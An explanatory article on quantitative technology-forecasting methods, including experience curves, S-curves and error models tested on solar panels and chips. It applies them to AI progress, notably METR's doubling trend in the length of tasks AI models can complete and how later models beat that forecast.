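# Technology-forecasting methods applied to progress in artificial intelligence

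## The main forecasting methods and the data they need

Technology forecasters try to predict when a technology will arrive, how well it will work, what it will cost or how fast people will adopt it. They developed their methods for aircraft, computer chips and energy equipment, and now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) by fitting curves to test results, prices and user numbers and extending them into the future. Many of these forecasts rely on assumptions from older industries, chiefly that each gain takes more effort than the last and that growth eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve. It is an open question whether AI meets those assumptions.

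In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces, surveying wartime technology and suggesting research. This survey arguably marks the start of modern technology forecasting, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). The RAND Corporation, founded in the late 1940s to assist the Air Force, developed more formal ways of questioning experts, and private companies took up forecasting in earnest during the 1960s and 1970s. Semiconductor forecasting began with a 1965 observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of components on leading chips had doubled about every year since 1959. Energy researchers later adopted the same tools because estimates of the cost of limiting greenhouse gases depend heavily on the future price of equipment such as solar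 panels.

The methods fall into five families, four of which are described here. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past data and continues it into the future. Experience curves relate a product's cost to the number of units manufacturers have made so far, rather than to time. Adoption curves track the number or share of people or firms that use a technology. Forecasters who reason by analogy use the outcomes of comparable past cases, called a reference class, as a starting estimate.

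Expert judgement, the remaining family, needs no numerical record. Its best-known form is RAND's Delphi method, which avoids the common committee problem of one forceful member swaying the rest. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. An organiser sends back an anonymous summary of the answers, the experts revise if they wish, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Some researchers object that the push for consensus suppresses valuable minority views.

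Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, give an idea of which numerical methods forecasters use. They searched for studies from 1990 to 2022, read 327 in full, and kept the 25 that described their technique and data and tested the forecast on data not used to fit it. Growth curves made up 28 of the 72 uses of a method in those studies: 16 S-curves, nine exponential curves and three experience curves.

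### The formulas

Exponential change is the simplest:

y(t) = y₀·e^(gt)

Here y(t) is the quantity at time t in years, y₀ is its value at the start, g is the yearly growth rate and e is Euler's number, about 2.718. Because y grows by the same factor each year, a plot of its natural logarithm against time is a straight line with slope g. The doubling time is 0.693/g years, so a quantity with g = 0.35 doubles about every two years.

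The generalised Moore's law assumes that a technology's cost or performance changes by a constant percentage each year. Moore's original observation concerned components on a chip. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) restates it in a form that applies to any product, as an exponential fall of cost with time, c(t) = c₀·e^(−mt), where c₀ is the starting cost and m the yearly rate of decline. The rate varies widely between products. In the data of Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year and that of beer by about 3.5%. The rate can also change over time. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts how the doubling time for components on a chip lengthened from one year to eighteen months and then to two years. The National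 Research Council warns more generally that a past trend is a poor guide if the forces that drove it change substantially.

Wright's law puts production where the exponential formula has time:

c = a·x^(−b)

The cost of one unit is c = ax^(−b), where x is cumulative production (every unit made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.38, the value that Lafond and colleagues estimate for solar panels, a doubling cuts the price by 23%. Theodore Wright published the relation in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. His explanation, which *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarises, was that workers grow familiar with the process, waste less material and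 get better tools.

Neither formula contains an upper limit. The logistic curve does:

Y(t) = L / (1 + A·e^(−kt))

Y(t) is the quantity at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth and A sets the curve's position in time. The curve rises fastest at its inflection point, where Y equals L/2. Its proportional growth rate is k·(1 − Y/L). At 1% of the ceiling, this rate has fallen by only 1% from its initial value, and the curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential, so early data cannot determine the ceiling. The Gompertz curve, Y(t) = L·e^(−A·e^(−kt)), also approaches a ceiling L but is asymmetric, with an inflection point at about 37% of L followed by a long, slow approach to the ceiling.

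### Sahal's result

Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law look like rival theories. One ties progress to making things, the other only to the passing of time. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that they coincide whenever cumulative production itself grows exponentially. Suppose that it does, at a yearly rate r from a starting value x₀:

x(t) = x₀·e^(rt)

Putting this into Wright's law gives

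c(t) = a·(x₀·e^(rt))^(−b) = (a·x₀^(−b))·e^(−brt)

The part in the last pair of large brackets does not change with time, so cost falls exponentially at the yearly rate m = b·r, which is the generalised Moore's law. This result assumes that cumulative production grows exponentially, which is common. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) examined 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* and found roughly exponential growth in almost every case.

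Wright's law and the exponential formula agree closely for solar panels. Over 41 years of data, the price of panels fell at m = 0.121 (about 11% a year) while cumulative production grew at r = 0.318 (about 37% a year). Sahal's formula then gives b = 0.121/0.318 = 0.38, which matches the direct estimate of b. Under Wright's law, the price halves once cumulative production has grown 6.2-fold, which takes 5.7 years at that pace. The exponential formula also gives a halving time of 5.7 years, so it is impossible to tell from the price record alone which law produced it.

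The match is sometimes worse. The following values come from Lafond and colleagues' estimates, and the ratios and learning rates are calculated from those estimates.

| Technology | Decline of cost per year, m | Growth of cumulative production per year, r | b from Sahal's formula, m/r | b estimated directly | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 47% |
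| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 17% |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |

The two values of b differ most in proportion for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose cumulative production also grew most unevenly from year to year. A test between the laws requires uneven growth. If cost falls faster when production surges, or stops falling when production stalls, the evidence favours Wright's law. Such episodes are uncommon because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out the ups and downs of yearly output. For magnesium, the growth of output fluctuated three times as much from year to year as the growth of the running total.

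The choice between the two laws hardly matters for a forecast that assumes business as usual, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to intervene. A government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them if Wright's law describes a real cause, but not if only time counts. A correlation between production and cost can't settle this, since lower prices may also bring in more buyers and so raise production. Lafond and colleagues also cite research by Funk and Magee, who found significant improvements in technologies that had hardly entered production, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Wright's law.

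### Performance, cost and adoption

A technology's performance, cost and number of users are different quantities, and a curve that suits one may be wrong for another. The Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford runs a forecasting programme that treats the spread of AI tools and the improvement of their capabilities as separate subjects. Tsai and colleagues likewise excluded adoption studies from their review, but several of the 25 remaining studies forecast numbers of patents or research papers, which measure how active a field is and are a poor guide to how well its products work.

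Performance is the hardest of the three to measure, because no single number captures, for example, a computer's speed, storage capacity and size. Nagy and colleagues instead measured progress in every technology by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They concede that this measure is crude, since a transistor inside a modern chip differs from the separate component that a transistor used to be. Cost is also hard to measure. Manufacturers seldom publish their costs, so researchers mostly use prices, which diverge from costs when a firm sells cheaply to drive out competitors or keeps its prices up while its costs fall.

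Although the three quantities differ in how they end, they influence one another. According to the National Research Council, early forecasts for the personal computer, the mobile phone and the Internet failed to predict the market because forecasters did not imagine how falling prices would combine with network effects, in which each new user makes a product more valuable to the others.

Adoption has a natural ceiling. If 1% of firms use a product and the share doubles every year, it would exceed 100% after seven years, so growth has to slow before then. S-curves are therefore a reasonable default for adoption, and Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) build a forecasting method on them in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. The forecaster still has to decide whether the ceiling is all firms or only those with some use for the product.

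Performance does not necessarily have a ceiling, so anyone who fits a logistic curve to the speed of computers, or to the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete, should give a reason to expect one. There is a good reason in the case of lamp efficiency, because a lamp cannot give out more energy as light than it draws as electricity. The maximum score on a test is a limit of the test and does not show that the ability it measures has a limit. Sometimes a limit is likely but its position is unknown. Engineers, for example, have long expected the number of components on a chip to stop growing at some point, without knowing where.

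Both the exponential formula and Wright's law predict that cost will keep falling towards zero, but cost has a floor, and the price of materials may stop the decline well before zero. Near the end of the 1977–2009 solar data that Nagy and colleagues used, higher material prices pushed costs up for a time. The researchers reported that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived.

### What data each method needs

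A computer can fit the formulas to almost any column of numbers and return a value for L or b, but whether that value means anything depends on the data.

- Every curve needs a stable unit. Nagy and colleagues admitted a technology to their database only if its functional unit stayed the same over the whole period. AI has candidate units, such as the length of task that a model completes, but no agreed one.

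- Every curve also needs a long series. The same database required at least ten years of price and production figures with no year missing. General-purpose language models have existed for less than a decade, so their records fall short of that minimum, although narrower fields such as computer chess have longer ones.

- Wright's law needs a count of production, including the units made before anyone kept records. Lafond and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that output had always grown at its later average rate, in which case the missing total equals the first recorded year's output divided by that rate. At 10% growth this comes to ten years' worth of output, and for milk, whose production grew by less than 1% a year, to more than a century's worth. The correction partly explains why milk ends up with an implausible learning rate of 83%. AI lacks an agreed count altogether, since models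 trained, computation spent and answers served could each stand for production and developers disclose only part of any of them.

- An adoption curve needs a known market size. AI has one as far as people and firms go, because governments count both, but nobody knows how much work each of them will eventually hand over to it.

- Analogies need past cases with known outcomes and some rule for choosing among them, such as having experts rate each case for similarity. AI has plenty of candidates, from electricity to nuclear power, and no agreement on which of them resemble it.

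- Expert judgement needs people who know the subject, hold a range of views and have no stake in the answer. AI has many such people on the first two counts, but a good number of the best informed work for the companies whose products they are judging.

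## How well the methods predicted semiconductors, solar panels and other technologies

A curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so researchers test forecasting methods with hindcasts. They fit a formula to the data up to some past date, extend it and compare the forecast with what happened next.

Nagy and colleagues used six formulas to forecast the costs of 62 technologies, whose records covered between 10 and 39 years. From every possible starting year, they forecast the cost in every later year. Three of the formulas were the generalised Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year lag. A fourth, by Goddard, relates cost to the current year's output, on the theory that savings come from large-scale production and not from accumulated experience. The other two each used a pair of predictors. Nordhaus combined time with cumulative production, while Sinclair,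 Klepper and Cohen combined cumulative production with yearly output.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, slightly ahead of Moore's law, whose errors grew a little faster as the forecasts reached further ahead. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance. Goddard's formula was less accurate over short periods, which suggests that experience lowers costs in some way that scale alone doesn't explain. Adding predictors made the forecasts worse, because with so few data points an extra parameter mostly fits noise. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

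Forecast accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and some of the best forecasts were for beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium. Judging how far to trust a forecast therefore requires an estimate of error for the particular technology.

### How forecast errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond derived such an estimate. Nagy and colleagues had drawn a trend line through all the past data and read their forecasts off it. That method treats any departure from the line as temporary, so if a shortage has pushed the price of solar panels above trend, the forecast for the following year drops sharply back to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead started from the latest price and assumed that the effects of shocks last.

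Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. Their model, a random walk with drift, is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in log cost, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The random shock n(t) averages zero and has a standard deviation of K, which measures how noisy progress is. After τ more years, log cost will be

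y(t+τ) = y(t) + μτ + [n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)]

The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it from the last m yearly changes. Their average depends only on the two end points:

μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m

The forecast is y(t) + μ̂τ. Subtracting it from the true value leaves the error

E = τ(μ − μ̂) + [n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)]

The future shocks are independent and each has variance K², so their sum has variance τK². The estimate μ̂ averages m past shocks, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the variances add up:

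average of E² = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from future random changes, so more past data can't reduce it. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover, and at longer horizons the trend term is larger.

Suppose a forecaster uses ten years of data to forecast costs ten years ahead. The average squared error is K²(10 + 100/10) = 20K², and its square root, the standard error, is about 4.5K. For transistors, K = 0.24, so the standard error is 1.07 in log cost, and the true cost could easily be 2.9 times the forecast or about a third of it.

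The forecaster also has to estimate K. Measuring errors in units of the estimated K raises the average squared error by a further factor of (m−1)/(m−3). This factor is about 1.3 for ten yearly changes, 2 for five and infinite for three.

### The correction for autocorrelation

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They deliberately used only five yearly changes for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

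Their explanation is that shocks are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one, partly because the published figures are yearly averages, and averaging smears a change in price over two years. To allow for this, they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

θ measures how much carries over. Lafond and colleagues later showed that, for long records and long forecasts, the correction approximately multiplies the average squared error by (1+θ)²/(1+θ²).

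With θ = 0.63, the formula matched the observed errors at nearly every distance from one to 20 years. The match is somewhat less impressive because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce it. When they measured θ in each technology's own record, the average was about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low to explain the errors. They point out that their records are too short to measure θ well. The larger value may also reflect something else, such as occasional lasting changes in the trend. For a forecast ten years ahead from ten years of data, the exact version of the correction raises the standard error from 4.5K to 5.9K.

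The table applies both versions to five technologies. The drift and noise are Farmer and Lafond's estimates, and the other columns are calculated from them. An error factor of 2 means that a cost double or half the forecast is one standard error away from it.

| Technology | Drift, μ | Noise, K | Forecast fall in cost over ten years | Error factor without the correction | Error factor with the correction |
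|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVC plastic | −0.07 | 0.06 | 2-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| DRAM memory chips | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | 41 | about 140 |

Technologies that improve faster are also noisier. Across the 53 technologies, the noise, K, was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly fall in log cost. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this and suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return. The exact future cost of a fast-improving technology is much harder to predict than that of plastic, although the direction of change is still clear because the expected fall is much larger than the error.

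Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate when they based each one on 16 yearly changes instead of four. Errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology's trend had stayed constant. If trends had often changed permanently, the older data would have been misleading.

### Does production data improve the forecast?

Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law and tested it on 51 of the same 53 technologies. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by using the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. It still only slightly outperformed Moore's law, mainly on forecasts furthest into the future, where there were few to compare. When one formula predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

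Wright's law and Moore's law had similar accuracy because, as Sahal showed, they coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially, as it did for most of these products. An earlier study by Alberth in 2008 found Wright's law vastly superior, but it measured forecast horizons in doublings of production rather than years. Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate for anyone who expects business as usual. Neither data set contains enough sudden changes in production to show whether Wright's law would do better when such changes occur.

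These studies are not fully independent. They all draw mainly on one database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute, and J. Doyne Farmer of the University of Oxford co-wrote all of them. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of the Oxford group's work.

### Solar panels

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. Coal prices showed no overall trend over 150 years, and nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive.

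Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most models of energy and the economy had underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, describes the underestimates as systematic. Random errors would fall on both sides, so a long run of errors in one direction suggests a mistaken assumption. One possibility is the belief, common in the forecasts that Lafond and colleagues surveyed, that solar growth would soon slow because the sun doesn't always shine and storing electricity is expensive.

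Farmer and Lafond published their own forecast for solar panels, based on 33 yearly price changes. They expected panels to keep getting about 10% cheaper each year and put the chance that a panel would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. Their parameters give a median 2030 price of about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to about $1.10. The range is wide partly because prices were far from the trend in the early 2000s.

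Way and colleagues used the same family of methods for solar energy, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They concluded that a fast switch away from fossil fuels would probably save many trillions of dollars, even without counting the benefits to the climate. The main reason to prefer their forecasts to those of the older models is that the methods had passed hindcasts, which are tests against past data, on more than 50 technologies, while the older models had repeatedly erred in the same direction.

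Trend-based forecasts of cost deserve more trust than those of deployment. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. They warned that they had no good error estimates for their figure and that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

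That warning was justified. Wagenvoort and colleagues, including Farmer and Lafond, now forecast solar output with S-curves. Their median forecast for 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours (PWh) a year, similar to all the useful energy people consume today. The low end of their 90% range is 18 PWh, about a fifth of today's useful energy. The simple exponential had solar reaching that share in 2027, but under their current method it could take until around 2050, though the two figures may not define energy in the same way. The team still considers even the most aggressive scenarios of the IEA and the United Nations' climate panel too pessimistic about solar, but nobody can check that claim for many years.

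Experts have also been too optimistic about a favoured technology. Farmer and Lafond cite research that found forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They recommend using expert judgement alongside trends because experts may share the same information, follow one another or have a stake in the answer.

### Computer chips

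Moore's law in its original sense is the best-known success of trend extrapolation. It is usually read as a single exponential in the number of components on a chip, sustained for decades. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, by Burg and Ausubel, instead describes the density of Intel's processors as a series of S-curves, in which it rose quickly, levelled off and then rose again.

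Both readings can describe the same data, because a staircase of S-curves looks like a straight line on a logarithmic plot over a long enough period, but they give different short-term forecasts. In a hypothetical case, density rises eightfold in five years, stays flat for four and then repeats the cycle, so it doubles every three years on average. A forecaster who fits only the five years of growth will estimate a doubling time of 20 months, and one who fits only the four flat years will conclude that progress has ended. A forecaster needs data from several cycles to get the average right.

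A forecaster who sees one S-curve flatten cannot tell from the curve whether another will follow. Further growth in chips depended on engineers finding the next improvement, which took more and more research. The long exponential trend reflects their past successes and does not guarantee more.

Nagy and colleagues, like Farmer and Lafond, cite research in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less. If so, a forecaster who extended the existing trend in the mid-twentieth century would have underestimated later progress.

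S-curves have described past progress better than they have forecast future progress. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared S-curve forecasts with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own recent values. It used counts of scientific papers in more than 170 technical fields, so the results concern research activity, not cost or performance. The two methods were about equally accurate for most fields, but for a minority of emerging technologies the S-curves' percentage error was about a hundred times larger than ARIMA's. Forecasts would be most useful for these technologies, which also have the least data for estimating where an S-curve will level off.

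### Which technologies get into the databases

The cost hindcasts all use technologies that somebody thought worth measuring every year, in most cases for a decade or more. Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find that met their requirements, so their sample depended on what data were available. Researchers seldom publish cost curves for products that failed after three years. Lafond and colleagues say their data probably have a strong sample bias because they come from experience curves in the literature rather than a representative sample. They also suspect that the once-standard finding that costs fall 20% with each doubling of production reflects the same bias.

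Farmer and Lafond also filtered their data, dropping 13 of their 66 technologies because they showed no statistically significant improvement. These included nuclear electricity, crude oil, maize and cane sugar. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but they applied the filter to each technology's complete record, including the years they used to test the forecasts. A forecaster in 1970 could not have excluded nuclear power on the grounds that it would become more expensive. Even with this advantage, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast over long periods, though the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

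The sample also consists mostly of chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies, while only four are computer hardware or similar electronics. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis. That crisis raised the price of the raw material for many plastics and would have been a severe test of the trends.

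Farmer and Lafond checked their results by removing a random half of the technologies, 10,000 times. The pattern of errors hardly changed, so the result doesn't depend on a few technologies, but this check can't detect a bias that all of them share.

The same problem affects which trends people discuss. *Metric selection bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the best-known measures of progress come from the fields that advanced fastest, with Moore's law as the prime example. Anyone who expects other fields to advance as quickly is likely to be disappointed.

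Predicting which new technologies will succeed is harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* describes the forecasts in MIT's *Technology Review* as poor. It suggests that the magazine put too much weight on scientific advances, and proposes looking instead for components, such as chips, that are already improving quickly. If this is right, trends are more useful for judging how much an established technology will improve than for guessing which new ones will succeed.

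### Applying the record to AI

The hindcasts support a fairly modest rule for forecasting AI. If something is measured in a stable unit and its cost has been falling by a steady percentage, the best simple forecast is that the cost will keep falling at that rate, with an error that grows in the way Farmer and Lafond describe. Prices for a fixed level of AI performance come closest to meeting these conditions.

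The error in such a forecast would be large. Suppose that the cost of an AI service has halved every year for five years, and that its noise matches the pattern across the 53 technologies, which gives a K of about 0.55. The forecast is then a 32-fold fall over the next five years. With the correction for autocorrelation, the standard error is about 4.0K, so any fall from 3.5-fold to 290-fold would be within one standard error of the forecast. This assumes that AI is a typical member of the group, which nobody has established.

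AI's short history limits how well its trend can be estimated, even though developers release new models every few weeks. Under this forecasting model, the estimate of μ depends only on the first and last values and the time between them, so fifty AI models released over three years give no better an estimate of the yearly trend than the earliest and latest of them do. More frequent data do help to measure the noise.

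The hindcasts are also evidence against assuming that an AI trend is about to flatten. Farmer and Lafond found that lasting changes of trend occurred in the data but were too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts. A forecaster who expects AI to slow down soon should therefore be able to name a cause, such as a shortage of electricity or money. Even then, the forecast can underestimate progress if the cause turns out to be weaker than expected, as happened with the official solar forecasts.

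None of the hindcasts tested a measure like the ability of an AI model, which is the greatest obstacle to applying them. They dealt almost entirely with the cost of goods that stayed roughly the same, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that it is unclear how test scores and other things researchers can measure relate to general intelligence. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the level of human experts. Some of the rise in such scores may come from test questions that leaked into the training data, or from developers aiming at the test. Even an accurate forecast of scores might therefore be of little use in predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job.

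The Oxford group now studies AI as well as the energy transition in the Oxford Martin Programme on Forecasting Technological Change, which Farmer leads. One of the programme's questions is which technologies might develop so fast that they pose risks to humanity. The programme will publish its data through the website Our World in Data, according to the university's Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET Oxford).

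## METR's exponential trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

One of the best-known trends in AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled human an hour. Unlike a test score, a time horizon has no maximum, so the same scale can cover weak and strong models.

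### How METR builds the series

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, deriving a trend from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

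1. Skilled people did the tasks against the clock. They had about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and the researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no such timing.

2. Thirteen AI models attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program scored the results. The researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure.

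3. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

4. They plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew the best straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

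Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures imply that β was close to 1. The formula then gives the model a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The logistic curve in the third step describes one model at one moment, so using it does not assume that progress over time follows an S-curve. METR fits an exponential to the models' horizons over time. Its web page tracking the series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, rejects a logistic trend because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without slowing the data cannot be used to estimate a ceiling.

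### The March 2025 forecast

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days) across models from 2019 to early 2025. They extended this trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one month, defined as 167 working hours, in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. This is the source of the widely repeated forecast that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks within five years.

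The forecast depends much more on the slope than on the accuracy of any single horizon. In the researchers' example, which starts from a 39-minute horizon, halving the horizon delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while halving the speed of growth delays it by 4.8 years. Because the task lengths span a very wide range, an error in one horizon also has little effect on the slope. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 METR note that it hardly matters to the slope whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds.

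The interval of about two years accounts for noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models, but not for future changes in the trend, which the researchers considered a larger source of uncertainty. The trend may already have been changing, since models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days. If growth continued at the recent pace, there was a 50% chance that AI would reach the one-month horizon in 2027 or early 2028. The researchers had much less confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because it was based on only six models.

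### Later estimates of the doubling time

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the set of tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and kept the old values for models from before 2023.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
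|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5, from August 2025, rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different trends. Even on the original tasks, growth since 2024 was nearly twice as fast as over the whole period.

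Measuring task difficulty in human time may also distort the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two, so a model's horizon can cross that range with little improvement in the model. The longest horizons rose from about four minutes in late 2023, with GPT-4, to an hour in early 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of that rapid growth may therefore reflect how little difficulty increases between two and 30 minutes.

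Most other estimates of the doubling time from 2026 are near four months. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's fitted results on his website, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 for 26 models up to April. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, made up a sizable share of spending on computation.

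### Testing the forecast

The seven-month trend has been public long enough to test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged set of tasks. Extending that horizon with a doubling time of 207 to 212 days gives a forecast of 3.1 to 3.2 hours for early February 2026, just over eleven months later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and METR (2026) put its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, nearly four times the forecast. Between these two models, the horizon doubled about every 97 days.

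The 104-day trend that Kwa and colleagues found in the 2024 models would have predicted about ten hours. Here the short, noisy record gave a far better forecast than the long one.

This test uses one starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already above the long-run trend line. A forecast from the line itself would have been even lower. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. Its software had included a penalty term that made every model's success curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes includes this correction, so the forecast would have looked worse without it.

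The measurement of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Excluding METR's public tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, and a further rough adjustment for errors in the task lengths lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes. All of these values exceed 3.2 hours. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found can't explain the gap either, because both models lie above it.

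A miss this large is less surprising by the standards of other technologies. Under Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data has a standard error of K√(τ + τ²/m), where K is the yearly noise in the logarithm. If AI horizons are as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies suggest for something growing this fast, K is about 0.9. A one-year forecast from six years of data then has a standard error of about 1.0, or a factor of 2.7. Roughly one forecast in six would miss by at least as much as the one for Opus 4.6, in either direction.

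For a forecast five years ahead from the same six years of data, the formula gives √(5 + 25/6) = 3.0, so the standard error is about three times the yearly noise. With K at 0.9, the true horizon could easily be 16 times longer or shorter than the forecast, a difference of four doublings, or more than two years at the original pace. An 80% interval for the one-month date would then be about six years wide, three times as wide as the published one. This calculation also assumes that AI follows the pattern of the other technologies.

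### Cotra's forecast and revision

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made a similar error in public and corrected it within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but she set her median higher because growth might have sped up.

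Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following month. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She put more weight on the task results than on the 12-hour figure, which she did not take literally. METR had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

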